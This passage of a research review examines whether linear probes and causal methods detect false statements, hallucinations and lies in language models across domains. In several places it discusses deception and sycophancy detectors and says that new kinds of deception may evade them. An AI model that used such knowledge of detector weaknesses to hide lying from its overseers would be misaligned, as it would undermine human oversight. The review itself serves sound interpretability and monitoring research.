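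Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes the finding that sycophancy is separate from other falsehood. Pandey trained probes on prompts from one template, in which a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. The probes were trained to tell wrong answers from right ones. On true and false statements about other facts, the probes had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

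These results are compatible with those of Ying and colleagues because the two studies use different labels. Pandey labels whether the user is wrong, which is close to judging whether a statement is true, while Ying and colleagues label whether the model abandoned its own answer. A model could represent the user's error like any other falsehood but represent its own decision to give in differently.

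### Comparing probes by their scores

The first view relies partly on the small cosines that Azizian and colleagues found between probes for different tasks, from which they concluded that the tasks have separate truth directions. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure because it gives every dimension of activation space equal weight. In their data, nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two probes' weights may differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without affecting their scores.

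They therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison by how the test data vary:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

In an invented two-dimensional example, two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The activations have a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second, and the dimensions are uncorrelated. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes look nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995, because almost all the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first dimension, where the weights agree.

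In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer between datasets (measured by R²), while the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. Small ordinary cosines are therefore weak evidence of separate truth signals. This doesn't affect Azizian and colleagues' finding that AUROC fell on new tasks, because that finding doesn't depend on any measure of similarity.

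The figure of 0.98 is less surprising given that one of the two probes in each comparison was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there. Any probe whose scores closely match it must also do well. The measure cannot predict transfer to an unlabeled domain, because training the test-domain probe requires labels. A researcher who had those labels could test the other probe directly.

### Separating general and specific directions

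Ying and colleagues' own position lies between a single truth direction and wholly separate ones. They propose a spectrum, with some directions that work in every domain, some that work in several and some that work in only one. To find them, they used repeated projection:

1. Train a probe on all domains together.
2. Remove its direction from every activation vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat.

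Each round gives a direction at right angles to the earlier ones. The first five all separated true from false well across the domains, and the first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test of insider trading. The general signal, if there is one, therefore isn't confined to a single direction.

The researchers removed these general directions, and others shared by smaller groups of domains, then repeated the procedure on each domain separately. Most of the new directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. An ordinary probe trained on one domain can use both general and domain-specific directions, which would explain why it fails on new tasks.

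A second method, LEACE, removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. When Ying and colleagues used it to erase information about one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect on their own data. These probes still transferred to some domains but failed on others, and which ones failed depended on the kind of truth erased. Ying and colleagues fitted a simple model to these results and estimated that most truth information lies in directions shared by three to six domains.

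Vicidomini's results also suggest that the clearest direction changes with the material. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main direction of difference between true and false statements separated them with an AUROC of 0.938 on well-known facts but 0.638 on a mixture of two datasets, where an ordinary linear probe reached 0.841. The gap shows that the direction with the largest differences can be a poor choice for varied material. It doesn't show that the mixture needs several directions, because the linear probe also has only one.

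None of these methods rules out a sum of separate detectors, which is how Azizian and colleagues explained their own joint probe. Ying and colleagues mention the same possibility for their general direction, partly because steering along it worked less well than steering along domain-specific ones. Testing on a domain absent from training could distinguish the two explanations, because a sum of separate detectors should fail there and a shared signal should still work.

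### Tests on unseen domains

Joint training can't settle this question, because every test domain was also in the training data. Ying and colleagues don't report training on all domains but one and testing on the one left out, and they warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. Their closest result comes from probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, which scored only 0.62 on sycophantic lying in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

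The best evidence for a shared signal on unseen tasks comes from Liu and colleagues, who reached 70 to 77 per cent accuracy. Azizian and colleagues ran a similar test with seven tasks and got much worse results. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues trained on 14 tasks instead of six. Another may be that Azizian and colleagues used answers that the model had written itself. A model that answers wrongly often lacks the relevant fact, but when someone else supplies the wrong answer, the model may well have the right one stored and can represent the mismatch. A shared signal of that kind would help to detect false statements and some lies, but not errors that come from ignorance.

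*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how much transfer can depend on the size of the shift. In a harder version of its game, the model has to work out the secret bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on two wordings of this problem had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on two other wordings. But a probe trained on the original game, where the prompt states the bit, had an AUROC as low as 0.282 on the queue problem, although a refitted probe reached 1.000. The training data from the original game included both honest and deceptive conversations, but this variety wasn't enough to find a direction that worked for both problems.

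More varied training data doesn't always help either. Cooney and colleagues took a lie detector trained on simple facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and retrained it on a wider range of deceptive situations. They tested both versions on 31 models, using lies told for many different reasons. The median balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to lies and honest answers, was 0.84 for the original and 0.81 for the retrained version.

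## The view that signals the model uses hold up better

The third view is that researchers should first find the part of the computation that produces correct answers, then read the error signal there. A fault in that part should keep causing errors as long as the model computes its answers the same way, but a signal that only correlates with errors may stop doing so when the data change.

### The argument from invariance

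The argument has a precedent in statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a target Y and many possible predictors in several environments, such as a laboratory with and without an experimental treatment. If X_S stands for the predictors that directly cause Y, then in every environment

Y = g(X_S, ε)

where the function g stays the same, and ε is random noise that is independent of X_S and has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of Y for given values of X_S is therefore the same in every environment, however much the predictors themselves change. Other predictors come with no such guarantee. A falling barometer predicts rain, for example, but not if somebody has turned the needle by hand.

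Peters and colleagues use this property to discover causes. They test many sets of predictors, keep those whose relation to the target is the same in all environments, and look for predictors that appear in every remaining set. In one of their examples, the activity of one gene varied more when researchers had knocked out other genes, but no significant difference remained once the analysis accounted for a second gene's activity.

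The guarantee requires that the predictors include all the direct causes of the target and that a change of environment not act on the target itself. A set that omits some direct causes, or replaces them with indirect ones, may not be enough.

Error detection rarely meets either condition. An intervention may show that one direction influences a model's answer, but the answer depends on many other directions too. A detector must also predict whether the answer is correct, which depends on facts outside the model. A model that has stored Sydney as the capital of Australia may retrieve it the same way it retrieves Paris for France. If a new dataset contains more questions of this kind, the relation between the mechanism and correctness changes even though the mechanism stays the same. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect causal signals to transfer better, but doesn't guarantee that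 they will.

Evidence is mixed on whether causal components in language models are stable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Changing the places and objects in the prompts barely changed the effect of the most important attention head, which went from 1.02 to 1.07 on the scale of the model's raw output scores. The effects of single SAE features varied more. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), however, reports that the attention heads with the largest causal effects were mostly not the ones that represented a concept the same way across prompt formats.

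### When a causal feature helps

An invented example shows when the argument works and when it fails. Suppose a detector can read two features of a model's activations, a causal feature c and a correlate r. Among right answers and among wrong answers, the two features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature has its own m, and its average is m for wrong answers and −m for right ones. A larger m makes the feature a better sign of error, an m of 0 makes it useless, and a negative m makes it misleading.

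In task A, m is 0.5 for the causal feature and 1 for the correlate. A linear probe trained there learns weights in the same proportion:

score = 0.5c + r

The correlate gets twice the weight because it separates the training cases better. For normal distributions,

AUROC = Φ(d / (√2 × s))

where d is the average score of wrong answers minus that of right ones, s is the standard deviation of the scores within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here s = √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.118. In task A, d = 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) = 2.5, so the AUROC is Φ(1.58), or 0.94. The same calculation for two other tasks, with the probe frozen, gives:

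| Task | m of causal feature | m of correlate | AUROC of causal feature alone | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In task B the model still uses the mechanism, but the correlate's relationship to errors has reversed. The probe falls below chance, while the causal feature works as well as before. In task C the model no longer uses the mechanism, so the causal feature is useless, but the probe still does well because of the correlate. Reading only the causal feature helps when a shift disturbs the correlate and leaves the mechanism in use, but hurts when the model stops using the mechanism and the correlate still holds. It is also less accurate on the original task, where anyone choosing by AUROC would prefer the probe.

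### Five tasks with known mechanisms

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the third view most directly, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks for which earlier research had found at least part of the mechanism. For each task they trained detectors on ordinary prompts and tested them on two kinds of changed prompt. They chose changes that made the model less accurate without altering how the task should be solved.

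| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the prompts | Model's accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (IOI) | Give the name that occurs only once in a sentence | Names of Chinese poets; reworded prompt | 98% → 83%; 71% |
| Prices (PriceTag) | Judge whether a price lies between two limits | Different currency symbol; typing errors | 96% → 91%; 80% |
| Cities (RAVEL) | Give the country of a city | Prompt format in another language; examples from a single country | 90% → 86%; 78% |
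| Exam questions (MMLU) | Choose one of four options | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on; a misleading fifth option | 65% → 60%; 55% |
| Harry Potter (UnlearnHP) | Follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of the books | Longer passages; reworded prompt | 97% → 96%; 92% |

The first step is to describe the mechanism as a simple causal model. In the names task, the model determines whether the name that occurs only once is in first or second position, then outputs the name in that position. The position is the causal variable, and the next step is to find where the activations encode it.

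For this, Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which subspace of the activations to exchange in an interchange intervention. It works as follows:

1. Take two prompts that the model answers correctly. In the base prompt, Anna and Ben are in a café and Ben gives a book to someone, so the answer is Anna, the first name. In the source prompt, Carl and Dora are in a café and Carl gives the book, so the answer is Dora, the second name.
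2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations h_base and h_source at one layer and token.
3. Replace the part of the base activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part of the source activation:

   h_new = (I − QᵀQ) h_base + QᵀQ h_source

The rows of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, so QᵀQ h is the part of h inside it. The base run then continues from h_new. If the subspace encodes only the position, the model should now output Ben, the second name of the base prompt. Training adjusts Q to make the expected answer more probable and repeats the process with other pairs, without changing the language model's own weights.

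The search used 10,000 pairs per task. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that give the expected answer. High accuracy is strong evidence of a causal role, because Ben is not the original answer to either prompt and a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce "Ben" so often.

Huang and colleagues then propose two ways to predict errors from the subspace. The first, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has computed the causal variable in the usual way. Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the first of two names. The detector takes the subspace values from that run and pastes them into runs on k other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model computed "first" in the usual way, it should now output the first name in each of these prompts. The score is the share of runs in which it does so:

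score = (number of runs with the expected output) / k

A low score suggests the model reached its answer in some other way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong. For tasks whose outputs are hard to parse, a second version uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens instead. Neither version needs examples of wrong answers, but each prediction takes k extra runs of the model.

The second method, value probing, needs no additional runs. A linear classifier learns to predict the value of the causal variable, such as "first" or "second", from the activations in the subspace. The detector uses the probability of the most likely value as its score. If the activations lie near the boundary between "first" and "second", the probability is low, and the detector predicts an error.

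### Results on changed prompts

Counterfactual simulation had the best AUROC on 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. With the Chinese names, for instance, it reached 0.997, compared with 0.767 for output confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt.

Counterfactual simulation was also more stable as the shift grew. In another experiment on the cities task, Huang and colleagues took all the example cities in the prompt from one country, and repeated this for seven countries. The model's accuracy ranged from 89 per cent with Vietnamese examples to 72 per cent with Surinamese ones. From the Vietnamese case to the Surinamese one, the AUROC of output confidence fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

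These results don't isolate the benefit of causal features, because counterfactual simulation also differs from other detectors in that it runs the language model many times and relies on a causal model of the task. A fairer comparison trains ordinary probes on correctness labels and varies only the probe's input. Huang and colleagues trained such probes on the causal variables, on the last token of the prompt, and on background variables, which are not part of the causal model. The averages below are calculated from their AUROCs for the individual tasks.

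| What the probe reads | Ordinary prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Background variables | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Causal variables | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The probe on the causal variables did best on changed prompts. The probe on the last token did no better than output confidence, which averaged 0.72 by the same calculation. The second result fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes rarely beat output confidence on new datasets.

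The overall averages understate how much better the causal variables do than the last token. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable is at the last token, so the two probes read the same place and score almost identically. On the six changes to the other three tasks, the causal variables averaged 0.81 and the last token averaged 0.70.

In two of these three tasks, the two probes had the same AUROC on ordinary prompts (0.955 for both in the prices task and 0.895 for both in the cities task), so nobody could have chosen between them from those results. Yet the probe on the causal variables did better on all four changes to these tasks, averaging 0.85 against the other probe's 0.78. The causal test thus gave information about transfer that the usual accuracy test didn't.

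When the names prompt was reworded, the probe on background variables scored higher than the one on causal variables, 0.749 to 0.665. The probe on causal variables still scored higher than the one on the last token, which fell below chance at 0.444.

### Limits of the comparison

In all ten tests, the task stayed the same while conditions that should be irrelevant to it changed. The third view predicts an advantage under shifts like these, which resemble the shift from A to B in the invented example. Huang and colleagues didn't train a detector on names and test it on cities, so their results don't bear on the failures to generalize between tasks that Azizian and colleagues found. A variable for the position of a name has no obvious counterpart in a question about the capital of a country.

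The method also requires a causal model of the task, which researchers have for only a few tasks. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, the causal model covers only the multiple-choice format, in which the language model works out the position of the answer and then gives the matching letter. It doesn't describe how the language model finds the answer. When the prompts included a misleading fifth option, the probe on answer position had an AUROC of 0.694, below the 0.770 of output confidence, though counterfactual simulation reached 0.810. Huang and colleagues argue that even a partial causal model can be useful, and that automated methods might supply more causal models.

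Causal influence alone wasn't enough for good prediction either. In general, subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy also predicted correctness better, but this relation no longer held as that accuracy approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly under a shift. The suggested reason is that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the cities task, for example, a model might always represent the city in the question correctly and still name the wrong country. Changing the represented city would change the answer, so the variable is causal, but it wouldn't help predict errors.

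Huang and colleagues therefore chose among causally effective layers by how well they predicted correctness on ordinary prompts. Their evidence supports signals that are both causally effective and predictive, rather than causal signals in general. The evidence also comes mainly from one model. They tried counterfactual simulation on two others, but only on the cities task with ordinary prompts.

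### Judging whether code is correct

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies the same approach to models that judge computer programs, and the detector predicts whether the model's verdict is right. On data like the training data, hidden states predicted this much better than the model's confidence did. After a change of language, a probe on the causal subspace was the most robust detector for the coding model Qwen3-Coder, with an AUROC 0.04 above the best method that used no causal information. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, no method was significantly better than the others.

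This experiment also addresses a possible objection to Huang and colleagues' results. A subspace has few dimensions, so a probe that reads it has less opportunity to learn accidental features of the training data. It might transfer better for that reason alone. The subspace for Qwen3-Coder had six dimensions, and random subspaces of the same size provide a control:

| What the detector reads in Qwen3-Coder | AUROC after the change of language |
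|---|---|
| Causal subspace | 0.70–0.75 |
| Random subspaces | 0.48–0.61 |
| Full hidden state | 0.668 |

The random subspaces did no better than the full hidden state, so small size doesn't explain the learned subspaces' advantage. In gpt-oss, distributed alignment search only partly succeeded, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.54 to 0.64, but the learned subspaces still did better than random ones at two layers (0.56 to 0.68, against 0.52 to 0.55).

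Intervening on the model for each prediction did not significantly improve on reading the subspace, unlike in Huang and colleagues' experiments. If this holds more widely, researchers could use interventions once, to decide what to read, and then run a detector that needs no more compute than an ordinary probe. But an advantage of 0.04 in one of two models is much smaller than the gains on the five tasks with known mechanisms.

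### Other signals described as causal

Researchers have described several other error signals as causal, based on quite different experiments. In most of these experiments, the signal that changed the model's output isn't the one that predicted errors on new data.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. At the last token of the entity's name, some SAE features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. The researchers selected the features that best separated the two groups across all four types of entity.

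They then intervened on these features in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown entity" direction made the model refuse to answer almost every time. Removing the direction from the model's weights, so that no component could write to it, made refusals much rarer. As a control, they steered with ten random SAE features. Adding the "known entity" direction could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Further tests suggested that the "unknown entity" direction works by reducing attention to the entity's name in the later heads that normally retrieve its attributes.

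The features also generalized fairly well. The SAEs came from the base model, but the directions still worked in the chat model. On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown entity" features were more active and the "known entity" features were less active. However, all four entity types were used to select the features, so the song titles don't test whether the features generalize to a new entity type.

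More importantly, the causal tests concerned refusals, not errors. Ferrando and colleagues used a different feature to predict wrong answers, from the older chat model Gemma 2B. It had an AUROC of 0.73 and was also active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. They didn't report steering this feature, so its causal role is unknown. A feature can track errors without affecting them. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026), suppressing features linked only to incorrect answers had no measurable effect on accuracy.

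O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, tested both steering and transfer. Their detector reads a news article followed by a summary, and a linear probe at the final full stop predicts whether the last sentence contains something that the article doesn't support. To test the direction causally, they added it to layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B at the start of each summary that the model wrote. They generated 128 summaries at each strength, and GPT-4.1 judged whether these contained hallucinations:

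| Steering strength | Summaries with hallucinations | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | below 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

The direction clearly affects the output, but it also makes summaries more repetitive, and the lower hallucination rate may be a side effect of that. A summary that keeps repeating itself has less room for false claims. A test of a similar probe in Gemma-2-9B supports this explanation. Across a million passages of unrelated text, the probe's lowest scores were consistently on repetitive passages.

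To test transfer, O'Neill and colleagues trained probes on one of two news datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and tested them on the other. The probes lost little accuracy, while detectors based on word overlap did much worse. This is a small shift, since both datasets consist of news summaries and the same model family wrote the false sentences from the same instructions. The probes that transferred also used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, whereas the steering experiment used a direction from layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, so no single direction passed both the transfer test and the steering test.

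Some interventions change what a probe predicts without showing whether the model uses the signal. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied 12 models on four question-answering datasets. They prevented later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether a hallucination probe's prediction changed. It changed for some answers, so the prediction had depended on information from the question. For other answers it stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question, so it had depended on the answer alone. Blocking random words of the question had little effect.

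This experiment shows where a probe's information comes from, but it doesn't causally validate the probe's signal, because it measured changes in the probe's prediction rather than in the model's answer. Signals that depended on the question were more common for popular entities and for questions the model answered correctly, while signals from the answer alone were more common for obscure entities. The two kinds of signal might therefore transfer differently to a new dataset, especially one with more obscure entities. Luo and colleagues used the distinction to build better detectors, raising the AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.70 to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B, but they trained and tested within each dataset.

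Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, did test transfer, but their intervention takes place inside the detector. The detector represents a response as a graph in which the tokens are nodes and the attention weights A are the edges between them. It estimates the importance of each edge as

S = |A × ∂L/∂A|

where L is the detector's own training loss. Edges with a small S contribute little to the detector's decision, and a trained layer then weakens or strengthens the edges accordingly. The language model has already produced its answer and doesn't run again. A large S therefore shows that an edge matters to the detector, not that it influenced the answer.

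Kong and colleagues trained the detector on each of four datasets and tested it on the others, using three models with about 7 billion parameters. Its average F1 score was 3.6 per cent higher than that of HaluGNN, an earlier graph-based detector without the adjustment. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. The adjustment may well help a detector ignore irrelevant connections, but this result isn't evidence that signals transfer better when the model uses them.

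Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, come closer to the model's output without intervening on it. They looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-9B that favour a wrong answer over the right one, and scored each feature by

C = z × d · (u_wrong − u_correct)

Here z is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and u_wrong and u_correct are the vectors the model uses to compute the output scores of the two answer tokens. C estimates how far the feature would push the output towards the wrong token if it acted on the output directly. It leaves out any effect through later layers, which may strengthen the push or cancel it. Chen and colleagues call the 100 highest-scoring features causal but leave changing these features and observing the output to future work.

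They trained a probe on these features with data from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and tested it on TriviaQA as well:

| Detector | AUROC on HaluEval | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 features with the highest C | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 100 random features from the same layers | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HaloScope, an earlier detector | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The selected features were better than random ones on both datasets, so estimating influence on the output is a useful way to choose features. But their score fell by 0.13 on TriviaQA, more than either of the other detectors' scores did, and their lead over HaloScope nearly disappeared. If the features caused hallucination in general, their advantage should have grown under the shift, as it did for the causal variables in the prices and cities tasks.

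## The view that causal influence and generality are separate

According to the fourth view, a signal's influence on the model and its usefulness across tasks are separate properties, so a test of one provides little evidence about the other. A signal could be general even if the model doesn't use it. For instance, a model might compute an estimate of whether each sentence it reads is true, but no later layer uses that estimate when the model writes an answer. A model may also use a signal that exists only in one kind of task, such as the position of the chosen option in a multiple-choice exam.

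### Detecting and steering favour different directions

Even when a model does use a truth signal, the direction that detects it best may not be the one that changes it best. Take an invented model whose activations have two dimensions. True statements are on average 3 higher than false ones in the first dimension and 1 higher in the second, so the difference of averages is (3, 1). Among statements with the same truth value, the standard deviation is 5 in the first dimension, which also varies with the topic, and 0.5 in the second. If the values are normally distributed and the dimensions independent, the best linear probe divides each difference by the variance:

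w = (3 / 5², 1 / 0.5²) = (0.12, 4)

This probe nearly ignores the first dimension, where variation in topic obscures most of the difference between true and false. Its AUROC is 0.93, compared with 0.68 for a probe along the difference of averages, (3, 1). But if the model's answer depends on how far its activations move along (3, 1), the first probe's direction has less influence on the answer. The cosine between the two directions is 0.34, so moving the activations along the first probe's direction has about a third of the effect of moving them the same distance along (3, 1).

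Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared a whole family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of averages, Σ is the covariance within the true and false groups, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe like the one in the example, and a large λ gives the difference of averages. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

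The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But on questions from TruthfulQA, steering along the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering along the difference of averages. For a second concept, whether a review is positive, the two steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept. A weak steering effect is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the signal a probe detects. The model may use that signal, and the probe may steer weakly because its direction was chosen to avoid noise.

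Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC. The difference of averages kept 44 to 93 per cent of its steering effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. They also tested transfer between models on the same kind of data, not to a new task.

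### Similar accuracy with different effects

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had earlier tested the same probes for both transfer and causal effect. They first used interchange interventions in LLaMA-2 models to find which activations affected whether the model called a statement true. Activations at the end of the statement had a strong effect, so Marks and Tegmark trained all their probes there.

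They compared logistic regression, the difference of averages and CCS, which learns from statements and their negations without labels. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the three methods transferred about equally well. With each method, probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller than" statements were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

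The causal test used the same Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations for a false statement, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and measured

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. These are the effects in LLaMA-2-13B:

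| Statements used for training | Logistic regression | CCS | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | – | 0.77 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | – | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | – | 0.70 |

If causally influential signals also generalized better, the difference of averages should have transferred much better than the other methods, but it didn't. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced the effect of the difference of averages from 0.71 to 0.26, which is even harder to reconcile with the third view. Marks and Tegmark call this result surprising and don't explain it.

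The last row of the table seems to show a direction that the model uses but that isn't general. Its training texts weren't factual statements and differed only in whether the final token was likely. Probes trained on them did worse than chance on some datasets where the likely ending is false, as in "The city of Paris is not in France". Steering along the difference of averages still had an effect of 0.70. But the Spanish statements are a lenient test of this direction, because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in them. A causal test on negated statements would have been more informative.

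The way Marks and Tegmark scaled their pushes also exaggerates the contrast between methods. They made each push just long enough to raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. If a probe's direction has a cosine of c with the difference of averages, its push is c times as long as a push along the difference of averages. Logistic regression therefore got shorter pushes as well as a different direction. In LLaMA-2-70B, the contrast almost disappeared for probes trained on cities, with effects of 0.55 and 0.58. Sadeghi and Becker, who compared directions at equal side effects, still found a gap for truthfulness.

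Researchers also disagree about how general these directions are. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and concluded that common probing methods don't find a reliable direction that transfers. Their datasets include statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe that can only choose between true and false may confidently label such a statement as one or the other.

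### A direction that steers on one dataset

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, give a clearer case of a direction that a model uses but that doesn't transfer. They trained probes on right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA, then used the probe direction to steer Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 other TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56 per cent without steering, 61 per cent with steering against the direction and 52 per cent with steering along it, a range of 9.1 percentage points. Steering with random or perpendicular directions changed the error rate by less than one point. The direction therefore passes a controlled causal test, though the effect is modest.

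Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did badly on other datasets. Across eight models, their average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, with Qwen2-7B the highest. When Cho and colleagues trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, Qwen2-7B's average rose to 0.905. They didn't steer along the jointly trained direction, so it isn't known whether the gain in generality reduced its causal influence.

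They also didn't steer on the other three collections, so the result is limited evidence about the third view. If the model doesn't use the TruthfulQA direction when it answers SciQ questions, a supporter of the third view wouldn't expect a probe to work there either. The result would count against that view only if steering changed the answers on SciQ and the probe still failed there.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* comes closer to such a test, although it concerns relations between words rather than truth. The researchers took seven relations, such as antonyms, and presented each through open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They ranked attention heads by causal effect and, separately, by how consistently each head represented a relation across these formats. The top 20 heads in the two rankings had at most four in common in any of the four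 Llama and Qwen models.

They then built one steering vector from the causal heads and another from the consistent heads. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to continue a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French, and the last word was "salty". The table gives the token whose probability rose most when they steered towards antonyms:

| Source of the steering vector | Causal heads | Consistent heads |
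|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The vector from the causal heads had the larger effect when the formats matched, but it also encoded the format of its source. The vector from the consistent heads had a weaker but more dependable effect. Both vectors changed the output, so the consistent heads aren't an example of a general signal that has no causal influence.

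### A general direction that steers the wrong way

Ying and colleagues looked for the opposite case, a truth direction that is general but doesn't improve the model's answers. They used repeated projection to isolate one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones in Llama 3.1 8B, then steered along each of them on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired every correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

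diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

with and without steering. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by about 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 0.07. In other words, the correct answer became about 5 per cent more probable relative to the wrong one in the first case, and about 7 per cent less probable in the second.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the choice of test may explain the contrast. SimpleQA contains only factual questions, which suit directions learned from factual statements. The general direction also had to fit examples of sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general one. Researchers would need to steer with every direction on several domains, including sycophancy, to separate the effect of generality from that of a poor match with the test.

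The general direction also influences the model's output. Steering along it made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one, whereas the effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable. If the model didn't use the general direction, steering along it should have had an effect close to zero.

Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that the contrast might also arise if the general direction were a sum of domain-specific ones. But the specific directions they steered with can't add up to the general one, because repeated projection made them perpendicular to it.

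The effects were also small. They were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. So steering changed the model's confidence but rarely corrected a wrong answer.

### Parts of a probe that the model doesn't use

A probe direction may combine features that influence the output with others that only help the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them in Gemma-2-9B. They used the general truth direction t_G of Bürger and colleagues, on factual statements that the model had to label true or false under an instruction to answer wrongly. An SAE with 16,384 features allowed them to rank every feature in two ways:

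- by its alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the feature's
- by the sensitivity of the output to it, the average of |∂M/∂zᵢ|, where zᵢ is the feature's activation and M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False"

Only 12 of the probe's 100 best-aligned features were also in the output's top 100, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

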